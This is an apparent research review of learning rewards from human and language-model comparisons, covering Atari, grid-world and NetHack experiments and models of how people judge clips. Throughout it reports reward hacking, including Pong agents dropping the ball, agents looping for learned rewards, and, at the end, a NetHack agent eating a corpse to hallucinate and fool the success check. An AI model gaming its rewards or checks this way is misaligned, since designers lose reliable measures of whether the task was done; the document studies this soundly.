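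The largest gap was in Seaquest, where the player's submarine shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before its air runs out. The agent never learned to surface. The experimenters had hidden the ends of games and replaced them with a small penalty, which an agent that stayed down could make up for by shooting for longer. Comparisons also poorly convey the size of a reward. If one clip earns 10 points, another clip wins the comparison whether it earns 11 or 100. The model can learn the difference between 11 and 100 only from other comparisons that happen to link the two amounts, so it undervalued bringing a full load of divers to the surface.

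The learned reward won in Pong and Private Eye, but both wins came from synthetic labels and demonstrations, so they are no evidence for human shaping. In Private Eye, the automatic labels probably explain much of the win. They trained the reward model to reward play that resembled the expert's, which averaged 72,415 points, and without them, training on comparisons made the agent worse than one that only imitated the expert. The researchers don't explain the win in Pong, where their expert usually lost.

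### What the raters rewarded

Human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider, a game of shooting enemy ships. Ibarz and colleagues think the raters probably shaped the reward there, but don't identify which behaviour the raters favoured. In most games the two did about equally well, but human labels were clearly worse in Montezuma's Revenge, Pong and Breakout.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters penalized deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Suppose that one in 50 attempts to reach the key succeeds and earns 1, while the rest end in death and a penalty of 0.1. An attempt then earns an average of 0.02 − 0.098, or about −0.08, while standing still earns 0. The penalty need not change the best policy, because a skilled player would reach the key without dying, but it discourages a beginner from making the attempts needed to learn that policy.

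The raters may have been following their instructions. The researchers modelled these on the instructions of Christiano and colleagues, who told raters that a clip showing a death was "definitely bad". That advice makes sense in games where survival and points go together, but in Montezuma's Revenge an agent has to risk many deaths before it finds any points.

In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Hitting the ball is a reasonable sign of progress in a beginner. The 2017 instructions for Breakout mention it before breaking blocks, but those for Pong mention only getting the ball past a paddle, so the raters seem to have added the preference themselves in Pong. After a miss, the game restarts with a ball that is easy to hit, and the agent learned to sometimes drop the ball to collect the reward for that easy hit. The agent that rode a bicycle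 in circles had exploited the same kind of flaw.

The raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This shaping created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Yet human shaping should have been most useful here, because a person can recognise a promising route long before it earns points.

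A likely reason is that the reward model received only the last four screens as input. Whether a move counts as exploration depends on where the agent has already been, and four screens usually don't show that. If raters approve of an agent walking toward a door, the model can learn to reward walking toward the door, but not to stop rewarding it once the agent has done it a hundred times. A novelty bonus, such as the one in Agent57, avoids this because it shrinks as a situation becomes familiar.

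Labeling mistakes also caused some of the damage. The contractors gave wrong answers 5 to 10% of the time. When the researchers had the program make mistakes at various rates, errors at the contractors' level made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where most pairs of clips contain no points and few labels are informative. If 20 of 1,000 comparisons show the agent picking up a key, a 5% error rate produces about 50 wrong answers, more than the 20 comparisons that could teach the model about the key.

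The reward model's allowance for random answers covers an error rate of only 5%. In Pong, at least, doubling the number of human labels improved the agent considerably, whereas very few labels from the program were enough to train a good player.

Some differences between the human and synthetic labels didn't matter. In Q*bert, the synthetic labels distinguished between a clip in which the agent changed one block and a clip in which it changed two, but the human labels didn't. Over 1,000 steps, both reward models still followed the score well.

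These explanations come from inspecting labels, agents and learned rewards after single runs. The researchers didn't train a second agent with different instructions, such as treating deaths as neutral, so they can't say how much harm each cause did. Still, the passive agent and the dropped balls are specific enough to trace to what the raters approved of, and bad luck in a single run would not explain that link.

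Demonstrations guided exploration much better than the raters' comparisons did. Without demonstrations, agents trained on comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough to improve performance significantly. This agrees with Salimans and Chen's result from the same year, in which an agent started from positions in one demonstration and learned from the game's own score.

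### When the labelling stops

In 2017, agents had learned odd behaviour when all the labels came at the start. Ibarz and colleagues tested a more favourable case by freezing the reward model from the best run with a full set of labels and training a new agent on it from scratch. This should have been easier than the original task, because the reward no longer changed and already reflected thousands of comparisons.

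The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed. This is a clear case of *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designer didn't want.

One cause was the timing of the learned rewards, which followed the score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25. If a model gave the reward for a key slightly too early, for instance, an agent could earn it repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away. In the original runs, clips would soon have shown this behaviour, and new labels would have lowered its reward. The researchers found lasting reward hacking only when they stopped the labelling, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily during ordinary runs.

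This protection is limited because new labels only correct behaviour that raters dislike. The human-labelled agents in Montezuma's Revenge and Pong received labels throughout training but still learned the wrong behaviour, because the raters' own preferences led them to it. Humans also corrected the agents more slowly than the program did. Contractors labelled new clips about every six hours, and the agent played another 1.2 million steps in that time.

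In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied why new agents fail when trained on a frozen learned reward. They used synthetic labels and a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. While the reward model learned, the original agent trained for 1 million steps in some runs and up to 8 million in others, with the same number of comparisons. Longer training made the original agent better but made new agents trained on the frozen reward worse.

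The likely explanation is that an agent that improves quickly produces mostly clips of good running, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the progress from bad running to good. A new agent has to start at that stage, which the original agent had already passed. The problem didn't occur in the small grid worlds that McKinney and colleagues also tested, so it isn't a general rule.

The grid worlds had a different problem. In one, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms, and the original agent seldom visited the other. The reward model had little data about that second room and sometimes wrongly predicted very high rewards there. Some new agents pursued these and earned almost no real reward. Averaging five reward models prevented this, because they rarely made the same overestimates. Ibarz and colleagues had used a single model, so averaging might have reduced their failures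 too.

McKinney and colleagues conclude that a reward hasn't really captured the task if it only works for the agent trained alongside it. In their view, the method then learns a policy and uses the reward as an aid during training. The same doubt applies to the 2017 Enduro result, because Christiano and colleagues didn't report training a new agent on the final human-labelled reward. That reward may have been better than the score, or the agent may have needed the whole series of changing rewards.

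*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit the harm when labels are few and the agent can't gather new experience. It trains several value functions and uses a smaller discount factor wherever their estimates differ most, so the agent relies less on distant rewards that the model may have got wrong. It also chooses comparisons on which the value functions differ, because differences in estimated rewards alone may concern states that a good player never visits.

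### Later tests with human labels

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2017 Enduro experiment with several human-labelled runs. The closest later test in Atari games is in *Uni-RLHF* (2024). Yuan, Hao and colleagues hired about 100 crowdworkers for a large set of tasks and collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five games. The agents learned offline, from fixed records of earlier play, with a form of Q-learning that avoids overestimating the value of actions missing from the record. The scores are averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

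| Game | Game score as reward | Synthetic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Human labels did better than synthetic ones in all five games, but the difference was large only in Breakout and perhaps Q*bert. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a sum of points leaves out. Human labels did better than the game score only in Pong and Q*bert, and the Q*bert margin was well within the variation between runs. Synthetic labels did better than the score by the same amount in Pong, so human judgement can't explain the improvement there.

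Human feedback had no advantage on Enduro here, but this was a poor test of the 2017 explanation. An agent that learns from a fixed record doesn't have to discover how to pass a car, because it can only use the passing in the record. The labels were also cleaner than usual, because the researchers gave workers five worked examples and discarded labels from those who disagreed too often with experts.

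Human feedback has helped with exploration in other games. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people each gave live feedback for ten minutes by moving a mouse up and down a scale. The agent added this feedback to the game's own reward. A network that had learned to imitate each person's feedback then provided it for another ten minutes. In two maze games, where the goal was to find a treasure or catch an opponent, the agents' success rates were up to 30% higher than those of the same learner without feedback.

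The agents with feedback also explored the treasure maze faster early on, though by the end both kinds explored at a similar rate. That fits the idea that people help most when an agent has yet to find the reward. Approval of exploration helped here but trapped agents in Atari games. One possible reason is that the screen in the treasure game shows all the ground the agent has covered. A network can therefore learn to reward uncovering new ground, which the agent can do only once in each place.

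Zhang and colleagues found that the same feedback made little difference in a modified version of Bowling, where all the methods performed about equally well. This version awards points for the fallen pins right after each roll, and the agent chooses the whole throw as a single action. That comes close to the test missing from the Deep TAMER experiment, which left open whether the agent bowled better because of people's judgement or only because it received rewards sooner. The easier controls, as well as the faster rewards, may have contributed to the similar results in the modified game.

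Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the feedback from those 50 people. They had noticed that people often reward an agent for exploring early in training and criticise the same behaviour later, so they compared ratings only within five-second windows, when a person's standards should be fairly stable. They trained one reward model per person on the resulting preferences, used a vote across all 50 models to decide which clips were better, and trained the final reward models on the results.

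After training for ten minutes with a person and 50 more without one, agents that learned from the pooled judgements outperformed those trained on the game's sparse reward in both mazes. They also outperformed agents trained on a dense reward written by experts, which rewarded exploring until the target was visible and then approaching it. Zhang and colleagues had treated this dense reward as an upper limit on what human feedback could achieve. This is the strongest later result in favour of human shaping, but it isn't an independent replication, since the two studies share researchers, games and data. The agents also kept the game's reward during the human phase, whereas the 2017 agents learned from comparisons alone.

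New human labels remain rare in this research. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses only synthetic labels in its main experiments and reuses the crowdworkers' comparisons from Yuan and colleagues for a side test. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) warns against relying on simulated feedback alone. In its study, eight people rated clips of simulated robots, and its method did only slightly worse with their ratings than with simulated ones.

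People and the score can disagree on individual comparisons even when the average gap is small. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a robotics study with five volunteers in which most labellers preferred the lower-scoring clip in some comparisons, even though the interface displayed each clip's score. They did so because high-scoring movements could look clumsy or indirect.

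## 2022 to 2025, and what people judge when they compare clips

The 2017 reward model assumes that each answer is a noisy report of which clip earned more reward. The program behind the synthetic labels did judge clips this way, but Enduro's raters tended to prefer a car that was closing in on another, even when neither clip earned a point. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggested that people judge how well the agent played compared with the best possible play. That would explain the shaping, because people who judge this way already take into account what a position is worth.

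### Two models of a judgement

In the standard model, people compare the clips' *partial returns*, which are the sums of the rewards within each clip. If these are R₁ and R₂, the probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

This is the formula of Christiano and colleagues, written differently. Knox and colleagues replace the partial return with the *regret*, the return that the agent gives up by not playing optimally. A clip's regret G is the sum over its steps

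G = Σₜ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

and the probability becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(G₁ − G₂))

V* is the value of a state for a perfect player. Q* is the expected return if the agent takes the given action and then plays perfectly. Each term in the sum is the negative of an optimal advantage, so a clip of perfect play has a regret of 0 and every mistake adds to it. If the game involves no chance, most of the values cancel, and the regret is

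G = V*(start) − ( R + V*(end) )

The regret model therefore counts the reward within the clip, but also how much the agent's prospects improved or worsened.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Suppose it starts ten steps away, where the value under perfect play is −10. In one clip it takes two steps away from the goal. It scores −2 and ends where the value is −12, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 12), or 4. In the second clip it takes two steps toward the goal. It again scores −2 but ends where the value is −8, so its regret is 0. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people choose each one half the time. The regret model predicts that they choose the second clip about 98% of the time.

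The models also differ when luck is involved. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it was still a bad decision, and its regret is the same whether the ticket wins or loses. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the researchers ask.

Judgements of decisions can also be more informative. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins a prize half the time and otherwise loses 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. A judge who compares partial returns without error ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss. These rankings are the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, so they can't show whether the agent should gamble. A judge who compares regrets prefers the gamble if the prize is 11 and the safe action if it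 is 9, however the gamble turned out. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret comparisons always determine the best policies, while comparisons of partial returns sometimes don't.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

To test which model fits real judgements better, Knox and colleagues had people compare clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Each move costs 1, or 2 on brick, and some squares contain a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that costs 1. Participants, recruited online, learned the rules with these values given as money and drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most three moves long.

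The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for poor answers to questions about the task, and another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 judgements.

The researchers measured fit by the average loss on held-out judgements, using the same loss that trains a reward model. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69. The partial-return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 54% and 57%, respectively. Neither model predicts individual answers well, but some of the loss is unavoidable because participants could call two clips equal, and the loss on a tie is never below 0.69.

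In a more direct test, the researchers grouped pairs by the difference in their partial returns. Within these groups, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3 in both groups large enough to test. This is better evidence against the standard model than the difference in loss, which depends on the choice of clips, because the researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree.

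Knox and colleagues also used the judgements to learn reward functions, then computed the best policy for each. With about 180 judgements or more, both models led to nearly optimal driving every time. With 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often than the partial-return model. This comparison included a second batch of judgements, which the researchers had chosen to improve the partial-return model's performance because it produced policies worse than random driving with the first batch alone.

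The results of this study support the regret model in a game whose rules participants had just learned in detail. Knox and colleagues made the test harder for their model by designing the map so that bad moves were easy to recognise but the best move often wasn't. Still, participants could see the whole map and estimate how far the van was from its destination. A contractor who has played an Atari game for five minutes knows much less about how good a position is.

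The result also casts doubt on simulated judges that add up rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites it as a reason to have simulated judges compare whole episodes instead of short clips. If two episodes start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, the two models make the same prediction.

### How the standard method learns a shaped reward

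The standard method fits a function g to people's choices between clips, so that the clip with the higher sum of g is the more likely choice. If people compare partial returns, the best fit is the reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if people compare regrets instead. The sum of optimal advantages then predicts their choices, so the same method learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which researchers treat as a reward.

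Potential shaping produces this same reward when the potential is the optimal value, as in the five-state chain. So if people judge regret, the method gives the agent an ideally shaped reward, even though neither the designers nor the raters intended this.

When the reward is the optimal advantage, the best policies stay the same for any discount factor. The highest optimal advantage in any state is 0, so no policy can earn a positive return. A policy that always takes an action with an advantage of 0 earns exactly 0, and any policy that sometimes takes another action in a state it visits earns less. The best policies are therefore the ones that choose only optimal actions.

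In principle the agent can skip planning and take the action with the highest fitted value in each state, much as TAMER, which Knox had developed with Stone, took the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and the other researchers recommend this when people do judge regret, because further reinforcement learning only adds work. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without first learning a reward or an advantage.

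To test whether a function learned from finite data is still well shaped, Knox and colleagues generated 100 random delivery grids. For each grid, a program answered 100,000 comparisons according to regret, without errors, and the researchers used the standard method to fit a function to the answers. They then ran Q-learning with the true reward, the fitted function or the exact optimal advantages. It learned fastest from the exact advantages, second fastest from the fitted function and slowest from the true reward.

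Wiewiora's result explains why. When the reward is the exact advantage and the estimates start at 0, Q-learning behaves as if it had started with every state's optimal value. But the experiment may exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers tuned Q-learning's settings on ten of the fitted functions and don't report tuning them separately for the true reward.

The theory may explain the Enduro result. If the raters judged regret, their labels gave A2C an immediate reward for good moves. The synthetic labels didn't, because the program that produced them compared partial returns. A direct test would have a program answer the comparisons using a strong player's value function instead of the score. If A2C then learned to pass cars, human judges would have contributed nothing that a value function couldn't. Neither paper tries this. In the 2023 experiments, a program designed to follow the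 regret model made all the judgements, so the results show what would follow if people judged regret, but not whether they do.

### When going round in circles earns reward

Comparisons don't determine the average level of fitted advantages, which was also a weakness of the learned rewards of 2017. The proof above requires the best action in each state to have an advantage of exactly 0, but the comparisons don't enforce this.

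Suppose the fit adds 0.2 to every step in the five-state chain. At S3, the last state before the goal, finishing earns 0.2. Stepping back earns −0.19 + 0.2, or 0.01, and returning earns 0.2, or 0.18 after discounting. Going back and forth forever is worth 0.19 / (1 − 0.81), or 1, so the best policy under this reward never finishes. Knox and Stone's Mountain Car agents went in circles for much the same reason.

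A negative constant has the opposite effect. It penalizes every step, so the agent may learn to fail quickly rather than take a long route to success. An agent that simply takes the action with the highest fitted value has neither problem, because the constant is the same for all actions.

Knox and colleagues examined this in 1,080 runs on grids of three to ten squares. They varied the number of comparisons, the length of the clips and whether the simulated judge made random errors. Each run compared two agents, one that treated the fitted function as a reward and one that took the action with the highest fitted value. The two performed equally well in 1,005 runs.

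For the other 75, the researchers predicted which agent would do better by looking at the most rewarding round trip, where a round trip is any path that ends where it began. If that trip earns more than 0 in total, the agent that treats the function as a reward will never finish, because it can repeat the trip forever. If every round trip earns less than 0, it will always finish. Either behavior helps if the best policy in that world does the same, and hurts if it doesn't. The prediction was right in 73 of the 75 runs, and both agents were close to optimal in the other two. The researchers had formed the hypothesis by studying 90 small grids, apparently the same ones, so this isn't fully independent evidence, but the reasoning behind the prediction is simple.

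It is harder to predict whether a fitted function will give some round trip a positive total reward, and Knox and colleagues couldn't say what determines this. Their partial remedy is to let clips continue past the end of an episode, with added steps in which nothing happens and the reward is fixed at 0. A clip in which the episode ends early then has fewer steps to which the constant applies, so the constant no longer cancels when a judge compares that clip with one in which the episode continues. In 30 larger grids, this brought the highest fitted value in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Agents that treated the function as a reward performed poorly without the extra steps and much better with them.

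Knox and colleagues suspect this problem is one reason researchers often give every episode the same length. They warn that even with the extra steps, a learned reward often pushes an agent too strongly toward or away from finishing.

### Training people to judge differently

If a method assumes one kind of judgement and people give another, researchers can change the method or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people judge in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, mostly with the delivery van. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Every participant learned the same rewards, so the researchers were trying to change whether people based their choices on partial return or on regret, not what they valued.

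In one experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return or its regret. This isn't possible in practice, because it requires the reward that the method is supposed to learn, but it shows how far people can be influenced. In another, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it. Other experiments changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

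| Intervention | Intended basis for judgement | People in the group | Did judgements move toward it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the number | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, judging another | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
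| Training in one game, judging another | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The improvements in the last column are based on comparing learning curves by eye. In the one failure, participants did learn to judge by partial return, but the reward learned from their judgements was worse than the one learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what can be learned from comparing partial returns.

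Training people to judge regret didn't carry over to a second game, in which a spaceship had to reach the Earth. Participants trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, probably because regret takes more work to calculate. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained participants' choices already fitted the regret model better than the partial-return group's choices fitted partial return, even after training. This supports the 2022 result with different people and a different game, though several of the researchers were the same and the participants again knew the rewards.

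The researchers also tested the wording in a version of the delivery game with tunnels that take the van to a random exit. The question about decision-making had no significant effect there. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people judge by where the van ended up, regardless of luck, but it moved their judgements significantly toward regret instead. The wording of a question doesn't always have the intended effect, though with ten people in each group, either result could change in a larger study.

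The 2017 instructions mixed the two kinds of judgement. The advice to ignore how the agent got into its situation fits the regret model, which measures regret from the clip's starting state. But the question of which clip is the one where "better things happen" sounds more like partial return.

### Judges who expect imperfect play

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best play, which is often unrealistic. It also poorly fits some of the 2018 Atari failures. In Pong, letting the ball past the paddle loses a point and has a large regret, yet the agent trained on human labels learned to do it to set up an easy hit.

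A judge may know the best play but not expect the agent to make it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is best for a perfect driver, but a judge who expects the car to make mistakes should prefer the long one. Their model therefore replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the judge expects the agent to follow. Knox also co-authored this paper.

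The researchers tested the effect on people with videos from a driving simulator. One group first saw the car drive safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, 138 participants remained, 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis also included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Still, the result agrees with the virtual dog experiment of MacGlashan and colleagues, in which the dog's earlier behaviour also affected people's ratings.

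Dandekar and colleagues also tested how a judge's wrong expectation about an agent's errors affects its return, using a simulated judge and a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs. When the agent carried out its policy perfectly, labels from a judge who expected perfect play led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for a judge who expected half of all moves to be random. When half the moves were random, the second judge's labels led to the better return, −7.36 compared with −8.45. But the correct expectation wasn't always best. When 10% of the moves were random, labels from a judge who expected perfect play led to a return of 3.11, compared with only 1.47 for a judge who expected the correct error rate.

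Other researchers have changed the regret model in similar ways. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) criticises regret-based methods for treating every clip as if an optimal player had produced it, which makes the effects of poor play look like bad luck. Its own method keeps track of which policy produced each clip. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares the best possible value with what the agent would get if it kept following its actual policy.

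Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, drop the comparison with perfect play and assume that people add the reward in a clip to a rough estimate of what the agent will earn afterwards if it continues in the same way. A judge can make this estimate without knowing the best policy, by seeing that the agent is heading toward its goal. Under this model, clip length matters for a different reason, because longer clips leave less of the future for the judge to guess but provide fewer comparisons for the same amount of viewing. In simulations with the running robot HalfCheetah, the best clip length increased with the number of steps the simulated judge could watch. These tests used no human judges, so they don't show whether the model describes people better than regret does.

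All these models assume that people look beyond the reward in the clip, but they differ over how well the judge expects the agent to play afterwards. Suppose a judge has some fixed policy in mind and compares clips by their advantages under that policy. The fitted function is then the game's reward plus the change in that policy's value from one state to the next. This is potential shaping with the policy's value as the potential, and the 1999 theorem holds for any potential. Apart from the problem of the constant, training on the fitted function therefore leaves the game's best policy unchanged, however well or badly the judge expects the agent to play.

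In the ten-step corridor, for example, a judge might expect the agent to toss a coin at every place. The correct move then earns 1/1,024 at the start and 1/2 at the last place, while a fall subtracts the value the agent had reached. A successful attempt earns 1 − 1/1,024 in total, and a failed one earns −1/1,024, wherever the agent falls. So the agent still does best by walking to the prize, even though the judge expects very poor play.

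*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a model in which a judge's choices depend on the reward in each clip and on the judge's beliefs about later rewards. It shows that an agent can infer the judge's goals whatever those beliefs are.

An agent that takes the action with the highest fitted value has no such protection, because it never plans beyond the judge's expectations. Dandekar and colleagues trained their agents with Contrastive Preference Learning, which also skips the planning, and this may be why a wrong expectation harmed the agents so much. Using the fitted function as a reward can correct judges' mistakes when they expect imperfect play, though it is unnecessary when they expect perfect play. But this argument holds only if the judge's expectations stay the same for all the clips. They probably change over a long training run, since people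 begin to criticise behaviour they praised when the agent was a beginner.

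## 2023 to 2026, with language models as the judges of play

If human judgements help because people know what usually leads to success, another judge with the same knowledge might do as well. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) replaced the human raters with Llama 2, a large language model. Its choices still drew on human knowledge, because it had learned from text written by people and its developers had then tuned it on people's preferences. An agent trained only on those choices earned more points than one trained on the game's score.

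### Comparing two messages

The game was NetHack, in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game. Llama 2 received only the short messages that appear on about 10 to 20% of screens, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens."

Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on the game score for a billion steps, in ten separate runs, and recorded 100 games after every 100 million steps. They then drew 500,000 random pairs of screens from the recordings. For each pair, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had to write out background information about NetHack, analyse the message on each screen and choose the one that showed more progress, or neither.

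In one pair of messages, the first reported a staircase up and an orcish helmet, and the second was "It's solid stone." Llama 2 chose the first, partly because a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. The choice was sensible, but that reason was wrong because the staircase led up.

The reward model learned from these choices by the same formula as in 2017, with a single message in place of each clip. Because Llama 2 never saw what came before or after a message, it had to judge each event by what such an event usually leads to. The agent then received

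r = R(m) / N(m)³

where R(m) is the reward model's output for message m and N(m) is the number of times that message has appeared in the current game. Messages in the lower half of the model's ranking earned nothing.

The agent therefore receives an eighth of a message's original reward the second time it appears and a 27th the third time. The total for one message never exceeds about 1.2 times the first reward, so an agent can't collect unlimited reward by opening and closing the same door. Because of the cut-off, the agent also mostly receives zero for bad events instead of a penalty. In Montezuma's Revenge, penalties for dying had made the agent passive.

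### More points without training on the score

All the agents used PPO and the same network design. One group trained on the score, a second on the judge's reward and a third on a weighted sum of the two. Over ten runs, the agents trained on the judge's reward alone earned more points than those trained on the score alone, and the agents trained on both earned the most. Klissarov and colleagues believe this was the first time deep reinforcement learning without the game's own reward had beaten training on that reward in a complex game where points are fairly frequent.

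NetHack gives points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going down to new levels, so rare rewards can't explain this result. Agents trained on the score went down quickly, since each new level brought points and more gold. But deeper levels have stronger monsters, and these agents arrived without the experience to survive them. Agents trained on the judge's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Those trained on both rewards learned to fight and used that skill to go deeper, which shortened their lives but earned more gold and points.

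The same conflict arises with the player's pet. It can help in fights, but the player gets points for killing it and loses the chance to score from each monster the pet kills. Agents trained on the score killed the pet in 99.4% of games. Agents trained only on the judge's reward killed it in 33.4% of games, though this rate varied a lot between runs.

NetHack's score can be a poor guide in two ways. First, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) calls the score a sensible measure of gradual progress but notes that expert players can win while deliberately keeping it low. Second, quick points can draw the learner into a style of play that earns fewer points overall. The second problem, not the first, must be why another reward led to a higher score. Discounting may have contributed. Even with the discount factor γ at 0.999, points that arrive 5,000 steps later count for less than 1% of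 their value, and NetHack games can last tens of thousands of steps.

The effect of changing the weights in the combined reward supports this explanation. Klissarov and colleagues got the best results when the score and the judge's reward had similar weights. As they increased the weight on the score, performance tended to fall, eventually to the level of agents trained on the score alone. They also added to the score a standard novelty bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching screens that a network can't yet predict. This helped little, so the agents lacked more than an incentive to explore.

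Training on the game's score might have produced a better player with a different learner or a much longer run. But the evidence is stronger than it was for Enduro in 2017, when only one run used human labels.

Rare rewards were clearly part of the problem in three other tasks, where the game gave a reward of 50 only when the agent reached the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon. On the easiest of these, agents with the judge's reward learned faster than the others, but those with the novelty bonus ended up doing better. On the two harder tasks, agents with the game's reward never succeeded, with or without the novelty bonus. Agents with the judge's reward alone made considerable progress, and adding the game's reward helped further.

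### How much did the judge contribute?

Some of the improvement could have come from the division by N(m)³, which encourages variety regardless of the judge's choices. Klissarov and colleagues tested this by giving every message the same reward and keeping the division. The resulting agents were not competitive with those that used Llama 2's choices. But the judge's reward also failed without the division. Llama 2's choices favoured messages about armour and weapons, so the agent kept seeking out these items even though it had no actions for using them.

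The prompt is another possible source of the advantage. In it, the researchers told Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". Agents trained on the judge's reward alone still played well without this instruction, but they scored significantly higher with it. Part of the benefit therefore came from advice a person had written, as with the instructions for judging the four-legged robot in 2017.

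A later experiment suggests that this advice may account for much of the benefit. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) tested a reward that needs no language model. It turns each word into a list of numbers, adds up the lists for a message's words, and measures how similar the total is to the total for the sentence of advice. It then divides this similarity by N(m)³. Combined with the game's reward, this method roughly matched or nearly matched Motif on the score and on three tasks with rare rewards. Without the division, it never succeeded on any of the three tasks tested.

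Word matching failed when the goal was more complicated. The researchers tested it with two opposite instructions, to collect gold without killing monsters and to kill monsters without collecting gold. The resulting agents behaved almost identically because the two instructions use much the same words. When a language model was the judge, the two agents behaved differently from each other. A language model may therefore add little to word matching in early NetHack, where many useful messages contain words such as "kill" and "gold", but help more when the goal is harder to express in keywords.

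The recordings are a third possible source, because they came from agents that had trained on the score. They contained no actions or rewards, and agents with both rewards sometimes earned twice as many points as the recorded agents, so Motif did more than copy those agents. But the recordings supplied messages from parts of the dungeon that an untrained agent would rarely reach.

Klissarov and colleagues tested how much screens from high-scoring games mattered by removing them. Performance barely fell when they removed screens from games above 700 points, but it collapsed when they lowered the limit to 400. The lower limit left only a few tens of thousands of pairs of screens, so the collapse may have come from having too little data overall rather than too few examples of good play. The agents' reward still included the game's score, so the test doesn't show how well the judge's reward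 would have worked alone.

### Hallucinating the oracle

The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The game gave a reward of 50 for finding the oracle and nothing otherwise. Nobody had reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Agents trained on both the game's reward and the judge's succeeded about 30% of the time, but almost none went below the first level.

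They had found a flaw in how the program checked for success. The program declared the task complete when a nearby character *looked* like the oracle, and a hallucinating player sees monsters change appearance. The agent stayed alive for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations, then killed it and ate the corpse. It then stood near another monster, not attacking even when attacked, until that monster happened to look like the oracle.

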